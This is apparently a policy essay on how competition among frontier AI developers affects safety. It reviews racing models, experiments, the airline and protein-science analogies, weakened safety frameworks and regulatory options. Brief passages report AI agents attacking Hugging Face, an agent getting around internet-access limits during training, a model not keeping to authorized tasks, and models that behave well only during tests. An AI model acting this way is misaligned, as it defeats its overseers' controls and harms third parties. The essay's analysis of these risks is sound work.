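The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose how careful to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economist's working paper, instead models developers that choose how fast to go. The race starts when AI can do all the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

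Going slower gives safety research more time. In Gan's baseline, an extra month of research lowers the hazard at every later stage by about 8 percent. But it also means another month of living with existing models, which are dangerous too. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 12 percent, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer accepts the delay only if the value of a month is above some minimum, called its hurdle.

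The hurdle is easiest to work out with dollar amounts. Suppose three developers will each be worth $100 billion at the end of the race if there is no catastrophe, and the one that gains commercial leadership will win a prize of another $300 billion. The prize is half of the $600 billion total, and each developer can expect $200 billion. Gan assumes that money loses 0.25 percent of its value for each month a developer waits. In the baseline, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08.

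If one developer delays by a month and the others don't, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it $5 billion. Waiting costs it another $0.5 billion, for a total of $5.5 billion. The delay makes the world a little safer, but the developer creates only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only a third as much hazard as a month's delay by everyone would. The developer breaks even if the value of a month is 8.25 percent, because a third of that, multiplied by the $200 billion it stands to lose, is $5.5 billion.

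A common rule that delays all three developers by a month leaves their odds of winning unchanged. The delay costs the industry 0.25 percent of $600 billion, or $1.5 billion. The industry gets the full benefit of the lower hazard to that $600 billion, so it breaks even if the month reduces the hazard by 0.25 percent. A racing developer needs a reduction 33 times as large to break even.

The same steps give a general formula. Let N be the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, k how strongly early arrival improves the odds of winning, and p the prize's share of total value. A month's delay costs a developer r + k(N − 1)p/N of what it expects to earn, and it gets back 1/N of the value of a month. Multiplying both by N gives the hurdle:

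Nr + k(N − 1)p

With three developers, r = 0.25 percent, k = 7.5 percent and p = 0.5, this has three parts:

- 0.25 percent is ordinary impatience, which a common rule has too.
- 0.50 percent is the hazard externality, because the developer ignores what its rivals would lose in a catastrophe.
- 7.5 percent is the contest for the prize.

They add up to about 8.3 percent a month. The contest matters so much because rivals gain the $5 billion that a developer loses by waiting, so the industry as a whole doesn't lose it. Each developer gives up a lot to avoid losing a prize that somebody will win anyway.

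### How the number of developers changes the hurdle

Adding a developer raises the hurdle in two ways. Each developer is responsible for a smaller part of the total hazard, and it has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize also becomes a smaller share of total value, which lowers the hurdle, but not by enough to offset the other two effects. Gan's results for two, three and four developers are as follows.

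| Developers | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With four developers, each spends 95 percent of its resources on capability, the most it can, because the other 5 percent goes to safety research. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding developers increases speed, although their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the developers, while Gan's gives each new developer its own computing power.

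In the table, Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given speed constant however many developers there are, so adding a fourth makes each of the others less dangerous. Gan also tries what seems a more natural assumption, that each new developer adds its own danger. The formula then gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 percent for three and 8.0 percent for four, so the fourth makes each developer slightly more willing to wait. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers, but this is because there are more places for something to go wrong.

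A competition authority should therefore ask separately whether another developer makes the existing ones less careful and whether it adds a new source of danger, two questions that the table combines. Gan's evidence that total danger increases is stronger than the evidence for reduced care, though it comes from particular numerical cases rather than a general proof.

### How far to trust the numbers

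The 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the three companies are inputs taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group offered the figures "for the sake of example" and described itself as "highly uncertain" about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. Gan calls the results illustrative too.

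Gan also assumes the speed of the race instead of deriving it from the model. Gan supposes that three developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chooses the value of k that makes this the best choice for each of them. At that speed the value of a month is 8.3 percent. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percent, so the calculation attributes the rest to the contest. If developers actually hurry for some other reason, such as fear of China or a belief that the danger is small, the calculation will attribute that to the contest as well.

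The fitted value of k implies that a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. If k were half as large, the three developers would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year, is low for a risky technology company. At 12 percent a year, impatience and the hazard externality would supply 3 of the 8.3 points, so the contest would have to supply only 5.3.

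Gan measures how much danger the contest causes by removing it from the model. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with racing and 6 percent under a common rule, so racing adds 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers the chance to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. But if Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

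The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting needs three times as good a reason to wait, whatever its reason for hurrying. In the example with money, the hurdle would be 2.75 percent for a developer that counted its rivals' potential losses but still wanted the prize, 0.75 percent for one that ignored those losses but had no prize to win, and 8.25 percent for one that ignored the losses and wanted the prize. Quoting the 91 percent without the 39 therefore attributes to the contest alone an effect that the two forces produce together.

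The conclusion also weakens if AI is less dangerous than in Gan's baseline. The next table compares the baseline with a case where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

| | 75% danger at full speed | 25% danger at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest before the externality | 91% | 69% |
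| Gap closed by removing the contest after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At a 25 percent risk, the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. Below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are enough to make developers go at least as fast as Gan assumes, even without the contest. That is awkward because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Gan reasonably replies that the danger of a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates. But a developer acts on its own beliefs, and in this model one that believes the risk is 10 percent would race even if coming first earned it nothing extra.

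The right policy depends on why developers hurry. If they hurry mainly to beat each other, reducing the advantage of coming first should slow them down a lot. If they hurry mainly because they don't bear the harm they do to others, they will keep hurrying until they have to take that harm into account.

In Gan's model, waiting makes AI safer because safety knowledge keeps accumulating. If that knowledge didn't grow, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and developers wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If safety researchers can learn little until more capable models exist, a month of early delay would be worth much less than Gan's baseline implies.

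The ranking of the hurdles is much more reliable than the percentages. For any positive values of r, k and p and any number of developers above one, the hurdle is highest for a racing developer, lower without a contest and lowest under a common rule. Anybody can check this by hand. The simulations are harder to check, and Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checking the output. Whether a higher hurdle means a faster race depends on whether the value of a month rises with speed, which it does in the baseline but not in every case that Gan tries.

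### Customers, liability and useful safety work

Both models assume that precautions only hurt a team's chances of winning the race. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, objected that a team needs at least some kinds of safety for its AI to work in the real world. For example, a coding assistant that deletes its users' files is unsafe and also hard to sell. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work.

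A race can be much less dangerous if safety work also improves the product. Suppose that half of what a team gives up for safety comes back as a better product, so that its score is its capability minus half its safety level. With a lead of 0.2, the runner-up then has to set its safety level 0.4 below the leader's to overtake it, rather than 0.2 below. The leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent. However, safety work that improves the product can also speed up the race. Teams would also get no product benefit from precautions that customers never notice, such as guarding against a model that behaves well only during tests.

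Customers who value safety for its own sake would have a similar effect. In Gan's model, such customers don't affect a developer's earnings. If a developer that delayed by a month for safety won $2 billion of extra business, the delay would cost it $3.5 billion instead of $5.5 billion, and its hurdle would fall from 8.25 to 5.25 percent. Extra business worth $5 billion would cancel out the effect of the contest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) addresses part of what Gan's model omits, by modeling how competition between companies in an AI supply chain affects their spending on safety.

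Both models also leave out liability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hits every firm equally, so the team that causes it is no worse off than the others. Suppose that team also had to pay damages equal to half the value of success. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, overtaking would be worth less to the runner-up, so the leader could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Liability works only if the company survives and can pay. It could apply to an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, but not to a catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry, because there would be no company left to sue.

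In both models, developers also make one choice and stick to it, so they can't watch a rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point this out about Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Racing to Ruin*. A developer that could see its rivals slow down might be willing to slow down too.

The largest omission is the effect on people other than the developers. Gan's common rule maximizes what the developers earn, and its hurdle of 0.25 percent leaves out both the people who would suffer in a catastrophe and the customers who would wait longer for better models. Counting the harm from a catastrophe would justify a longer delay, while counting the customers' wait would justify a shorter one. A legislature has to weigh both, so it shouldn't assume that the pace the developers would choose together is right for the public.

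## Checking whether competition has lowered safety in practice

Both models predict that a developer takes less care when a rival is close behind. Nobody can test this by watching the same developer with and without rivals, so the evidence comes from an online experiment, from other fields in which people compete, and from what AI developers have done. In each case, it is hard to work out what would have happened without the rivals.

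### Volunteers in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of the 338 who supplied usable data. They paired strangers and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

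The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from then on, for an average of nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

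The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race and how often the participants chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Share of actual choices that were Unsafe | 64% | 56% | 56% |

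A player can win the race against a careful rival with a single Unsafe choice, so the temptation to choose Unsafe is strong even when the risk is high. At the two higher risk levels, players do much worse when both always choose Unsafe than when neither does.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people who liked gambles would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent and found moderately more Unsafe play in it.

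The findings about rivalry come from patterns that the researchers looked for afterwards, and such patterns are more likely to be flukes than confirmed predictions are. The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. If a player who had just chosen Safe had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next, seeing the rival choose Unsafe raised that chance to about 65 percent. In the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others in general, the increase is only from 50 to 57 percent and could just about be chance (p = 0.057).

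The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would have had about a 57 percent chance if they were one step further behind. The result is barely statistically significant if the analysis accounts for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant if it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were if anything more likely to choose it again. This may be partly because reckless players tend to be in front.

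The rules also meant that only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could earn 1.4 units more in each round by choosing Unsafe, without any risk. A real developer that has fallen behind and causes an accident, however, bears at least some of the harm.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much rivalry contributed to Unsafe play, but the payoffs suggest that it contributed a lot. Suppose a lone player were certain of the 100 units, and earned 1 unit for each Safe round and 2 for each Unsafe one. Nine Safe rounds would bring in 109 units. Switching one of them to Unsafe would lower the expected total to 103 at a maximum risk of 60 percent, and to just under 109 at 10 percent. A lone player who cared only about earnings would therefore never choose Unsafe, though some people would probably have chosen it anyway, out of curiosity or by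 mistake.

The experiment is weak evidence about how companies behave. A board decides over months, with advisers and much more than £2 at stake. The danger in the game also fell only on the player who created it, whereas much of the danger from AI falls on outsiders. The copying is most likely to apply to companies, since developers also watch and respond to their rivals.

### Rushed science

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this competition to measure how racing affects the quality of research. Biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected their data and scores how well each structure fits that data. The scores are objective, so measuring quality doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

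Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They counted a structure as part of a race if another team was working on the same protein, or a very similar one, at the same time. Scientists can't see how many rivals they have until it is too late, so this is an imperfect measure of the competition they felt. Hill and Stein therefore also used what biologists knew beforehand, such as the species a protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it, to predict how many citations each structure would receive. More important proteins should attract more rivals.

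Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Scientists outside the big public programs were about 10 percent likely to be in a race for the more important structures, compared with 6 percent for the less important ones. They finished the more important structures two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a structure that far below average is worse than about three-quarters of all structures.

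Allowing for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the gap in quality between work on more and less important proteins by only about a tenth, so the gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work with. Individual senior scientists also did worse work on their more important proteins than on their others, so the gap isn't just due to careless scientists choosing important proteins.

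Publicly funded structural-genomics groups offer a comparison, because they have much less reason to worry about coming first. They set out to map as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Their structures were also worse for more important proteins, but the decline in quality was much smaller. The difference between these groups and other scientists in the field suggests that competition made scientists finish important structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider the quality estimate conservative, because the genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

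They also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields. Those told to imagine more competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

This is the best evidence that racing lowers the quality of work, and it gives a reasonable account of what would have happened without racing. However, later teams repaired most of the poor structures. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per repair. AI developers can also patch many faults after release, but patching a fault after it has caused a catastrophe would be too late.

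Taking away the reward for being first doesn't have to slow work down. On average, the genomics groups also released their structures more than a year sooner than everyone else, mainly because they rarely stopped to write a paper.

### Airlines after deregulation

US airlines are a well-known example of an industry that did not become more dangerous when competition increased. The government controlled fares and routes until 1978. After that, airlines could undercut each other and new ones could enter the market, and many people expected them to cut spending on maintenance and training.

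In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) extended the 1955–1977 trend in airline accidents into the following years and found that actual accident rates stayed close to it. The rate was slightly above the trend from 1987 to 1990, but that period is too short to mean much. Oster (2012) reports that fatal accidents among the established airlines fell from 0.46 per million departures in 1970–78 to 0.22 in 1979–85. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which skimping on maintenance would be expected to increase, fell by 71 percent, more than accidents in general.

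The trend is only a guess at what would have happened without deregulation. Savage (1999) found that accident rates had stopped falling by 1980, although fatality rates continued to decline. He attributes this mainly to a lack of new safety technology, but researchers who expected better technology would judge deregulation more harshly. The regulated airlines also competed, on service because they couldn't compete on price, so the comparison is between two kinds of competition.

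New airlines had a worse record of passenger deaths than established ones. Rose cites figures for domestic jet flights in 1979–86 that put a passenger's chance of dying on a flight at 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. The risk across all airlines was 1 in 7.4 million, about 60 percent higher than on the established airlines alone but still a third of what it was before deregulation. Only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, so a few crashes account for the difference. Most studies of all accidents, including minor ones, found the new airlines no worse.

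The established airlines don't seem to have become more careless, but the newcomers may have added some danger of their own. The same distinction appears in Gan's model when a developer is added.

Airlines' profits were also linked to their safety. In Rose's study of 35 airlines over three decades, a profit margin 5 percentage points higher was followed by about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year, and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines, and may not have existed for the largest. Competition that wipes out profits could therefore reduce safety even if competition in general does not.

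Airlines stayed safe after the 1978 reform while a regulator still oversaw their safety. The reform left safety rules alone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Let's Not--the Problems Lie Elsewhere* pointed out when the reform came under attack in 1986. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to inspect aircraft and license pilots. At about the same time as the reform, it tightened the rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger fatality rate more than halved. Airlines could compete on price, but not by skipping inspections. Frontier AI developers in the United States have no such regulator, so the airlines' record doesn't show that AI needs no special treatment.

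### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later reasoning model. The sources blamed the pressure to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

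OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation would have shortened testing even without rivals, and GPT-4 also involved more unknowns than most later models. But if automation made every test ten times faster, six months of testing would still take about 18 days. The sources also described changes that automation doesn't explain. OpenAI had promised to give its models extra training to see how dangerous a determined user could make them, but had done so only with older, weaker models. It also tested unfinished versions of some models rather than the released versions, though it said the two were almost identical.

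The rivals' role is clearer in two changes to written policy. Since 2023, frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which say what dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions they will take if they find them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

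The clause would be pointless without rivals, so OpenAI almost certainly would not have written it if it had none. It puts in writing the kind of copying seen in the experiment. However, it shows what OpenAI is willing to do rather than what it has done, and its conditions might prevent a small lapse by one rival from lowering everyone's standards.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If leads stay as small as they have been since 2024, Anthropic would seldom have to pause under the new condition.

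The old promise gave staff and outsiders something to hold Anthropic to, even if the company would never have kept it and the new policy is just more candid. A developer with no rivals would have had no reason to make its caution depend on how far ahead it was.

### Frameworks, pauses and customers

Safety frameworks are also the best example of developers copying each other's precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This sequence fits Amodei's account of a race to the top.

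Governments also pushed developers to write safety frameworks. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Some developers would presumably have written one without a rival's example. OpenAI and Anthropic later weakened their frameworks because of rivals, making some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. Copying a framework is easy, so a harder test is whether a developer will follow it when doing so costs money.

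In the summer of 2026, two developers accepted delays for the sake of safety. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

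On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would stop most training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

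These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. Rivals are so closely matched that stopping for even two weeks puts a developer at real risk of falling behind.

The pauses are weaker evidence that competition makes developers safer. Each followed an accident or a bad test result, and a monopolist would probably have reacted the same way. A model that goes beyond its instructions is also hard to sell, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody knows whether the pauses would have been longer, or would have come before the accidents, if no rival had been close.

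Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that customers will not buy unsafe products, so developers don't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of a model as an example.

Airline data give some idea of how strongly customers react to accidents. Rose reports that after a DC-10 crashed in 1989, about one in three people who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it during the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were within 10 percent of their earlier level. Airlines that had a fatal accident after deregulation lost 10 to 15 percent of a month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. Before deregulation, accidents had almost no effect on traffic. Competition may therefore have helped safety a little by giving nervous passengers another airline to choose, although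 the estimates are imprecise.

That loss is about 1 percent of a year's traffic. In the invented example of two AI developers in a race, testing became worthwhile only if skipping it cost a developer more than 28 percent of its yearly business, or $1.4 billion out of $5 billion. The airlines also lost passengers only after a widely reported fatal crash. An AI developer's customers can't see a skipped test, and they may not care about an accident that happens to somebody else, like the one at Hugging Face. Zuckerberg is probably right about faults that customers notice, but his argument is much weaker for harm to strangers.

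### Signs an outsider can track

A legislator or competition authority can notice a decline in safety without settling these arguments. Outsiders can check for four signs, or could if developers published a few dates.

| Sign | What to record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer days of testing | How long testers had the version that the developer released | Faster automated tests, or only a small update |
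| Delayed safety reports | Days from release to the full report | An early release to a small group of users |
| Weakened commitments | Every duty that a new framework drops or makes conditional on rivals | Evidence that a danger is smaller than it seemed |
| Releases timed to a rival's | Days to the nearest major release by a rival | Coincidence |

Testing time is the most informative of these and the hardest to obtain. The figures for GPT-4 and o3 became public only because people talked to a newspaper. Counting days can also mislead, because ten people testing for a week do more than one person testing for a month. An outsider should therefore ask which tests the developer ran last time but skipped this time.

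The timing of safety reports is easier to check, because anyone can compare a report's publication date with the model's release date. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, too late to inform the decision to release it.

Release dates need careful interpretation because two releases can fall close together by chance. Seventeen models took the lead on Epoch AI's index in the roughly 850 days between February 2024 and June 2026, so a release on a random day would have had about a 6 percent chance of falling within a day of one of them, and a higher chance if minor models count. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, looks deliberately timed, but one close pair of dates is weak evidence. Five from the same developer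 would be hard to explain by chance. Even a deliberately timed release does no harm if the developer had already finished testing, so release dates are most useful alongside the number of days of testing.

The records would be more useful if outsiders compared them with how close the rivals were, as Hill and Stein did with proteins. GPT-4 had six months of testing and then led for almost a year, while o3 had days of testing and was released when it had several close rivals. Two models are far too few to show a pattern. If testing times for 20 or 30 models were public, anyone could check whether developers test less when a rival is close and more again when the rival falls behind.

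## Choosing a response

Someone deciding whether to leave competition alone, guide it, manage it or avoid it can start by comparing the benefits and risks of adding another competitor.

### The break-even rule

Another competitor is worth having if its benefit exceeds the added probability of disaster multiplied by the loss from a disaster. Suppose a new developer would bring 10 units of benefit through lower prices and faster progress, and a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units. One percentage point of added risk cancels the gain, because 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The benefit and the loss both have to include everyone affected, not just the developers and their customers.

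The rule depends on the risk that one more developer adds, which can be very different from the total risk. In Gan's baseline, a third developer raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent, so it would have to bring 220 units of benefit to be worth having. A fourth raises the chance by 6 points and would have to bring 60. A fifth adds no risk, because the first four are already going as fast as they can. These figures follow from assumed inputs, and a fifth developer does add risk if each one brings its own danger. Still, once several developers are racing at full speed, keeping out one more may achieve much less than slowing down the others.

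Nobody knows the added risk precisely, so the estimate should be the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a new developer adds 0.1 points of risk and a 10 percent chance that it adds 10 points. The average is 1.09 points, which is just over the break-even point, even though the developer will probably add only 0.1 points.

We can use the same arithmetic to compare the four responses. In this invented example, each response lowers the risk but also loses some of the 10 units of benefit.

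| Response | Benefit kept | Added risk | Net benefit if a disaster costs 1,000 | Net benefit if a disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 10 | 2 points | −10 | 8 |
| Guide | 9 | 1.2 points | −3 | 7.8 |
| Manage | 7 | 0.3 points | 4 | 6.7 |
| Avoid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Managing competition is best if a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and leaving it alone is best if the loss would be 100. But if developers could easily cheat on the common limits, so that managing competition only cut the added risk to 1 point, managing it would have a net benefit of −3 at the higher loss, and avoiding competition would be better.

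Nobody can fill in this table for AI with much confidence, but five tests give a rougher idea of which response is likely to work best.

### Five tests

Drug companies also gain a lot from coming first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests the most likely reason is that customers, courts and regulators make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Most of the tests check whether those pressures would work on a particular AI activity.

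**Who bears the harm?** Buyers can refuse to pay for a product that might hurt them, but they have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the vehicles' owners. Liability can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but only if the victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

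**Can buyers see the risk?** Most buyers of AI can't inspect a model, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a bad plan if the first accident might be a catastrophe. The developer may not understand the risk either. If it wrongly believes its model is safe, a bigger penalty won't change its behavior much, and independent testing would be more useful.

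**How much more does the first developer earn?** The first company can lock in customers and secure scarce chips and staff, but latecomers can copy its research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulations. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that latecomers often have the greater advantage, and so present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also point out that developers may be competing to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular goal. The worst case is a sudden leap that puts one developer years ahead, because customers and courts would react too late to influence that developer.

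**Can anyone undo the harm?** Irreversible harm calls for precautions beforehand, because customers and courts mostly punish harm after it has happened. A developer can refund a customer or patch a faulty program, but it can't recall a virus after release.

**Could anyone check a rule, and would it cover the main rivals?** Many developers already operate outside a given legislature's control, and others can move abroad. According to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026), Chinese models received about 48 percent of requests in one week of October on OpenRouter, a platform that lets software developers choose between models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 percent. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but a rule that bound only American developers would miss nearly half of the requests there.

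If buyers bear the harm and can judge it, ordinary law is usually enough. If the harm falls on outsiders or is invisible to buyers, but is limited and traceable, guiding competition should work, because a penalty or a disclosure duty can correct developers' incentives. Managing competition makes more sense if the harm is irreversible or the reward for coming first is too large for any realistic penalty to outweigh.

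If nobody could check whether developers were keeping to common limits, avoiding the activity may be the better choice, since it is often easier to detect an activity than to measure whether it exceeds a limit. But a ban that the main rivals ignore mostly changes who wins. A government facing such rivals can still guide its own developers while it works on an agreement and a way to check compliance.

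### How much trust restraint requires

Rivals sometimes restrain themselves without a rule. In the earlier example of two developers, skipping the safety test paid better whatever the other did, so trusting the other to test gave neither a reason to test. Now suppose the government withholds $2 billion of contracts from a developer that skips the test while its rival runs it. Each developer still gets $5 billion if both test, but skipping alone brings in $4.4 billion instead of $6.4 billion, so a developer that trusts its rival to test earns more by testing too.

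If its rival skips testing, a developer still gets only $1.6 billion by testing, compared with $3 billion by skipping too. If p is the probability that the rival tests, testing pays better when 5p + 1.6(1 − p) is greater than 4.4p + 3(1 − p), which is when p is above 0.7. If the government also gave $0.8 billion of business to a developer that tested alone, p would only have to be above 0.5.

The factors Askell and colleagues identify either lower the trust developers need to cooperate or increase the trust they have. Closely matched rivals need more trust because they gain more from cheating. Repeated dealings help because a developer that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later. Trust also tends to reinforce itself, so a visible cooperative step by one developer can encourage another, while a visible betrayal can cause trust to keep falling.

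### When profit-seeking rivals slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can set their speeds anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while both companies stay within what safety knowledge can handle. If either goes beyond it, both face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good.

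A company's profit grows at rate a as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate b as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow at a − b. If both advance no faster than safety does, their profits grow at only g(a − b), but they face no danger.

With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.04 a year, racing makes profits grow by 4 percent a year and pacing by 2 percent. Racing therefore adds 2 percentage points of growth. A hazard of 2 percent a year reduces expected profits by the same amount, so it cancels the gain. Pacing pays both companies at least as well as racing when:

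effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

Here the threshold is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The hazard may rise as the companies get further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

The formula comes from comparing the value of two streams of profit. With a discount rate r and a hazard h, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) times current annual profit and racing is worth 1/(r + h − (a − b)) times. If r is 10 percent, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years if h is 1 percent and 11.1 years if h is 3 percent.

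Mutual racing can't last above a higher threshold, (1 − g)a, which is 5 percent a year if a = 0.10 and b = 0.06.

| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

The higher threshold applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. By slowing down, the leader gives up 5 percentage points of growth, half of the 10 percent that its own progress would bring. Its rival's progress hurts it either way. The leader will slow down on its own only if the hazard is higher than those 5 points.

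Between the thresholds, both companies would do better by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A credible agreement can be enough, because neither gains by breaking it if a breach would start a race. Below 2 percent, an agreement would need penalties, because each company would gain by breaking it.

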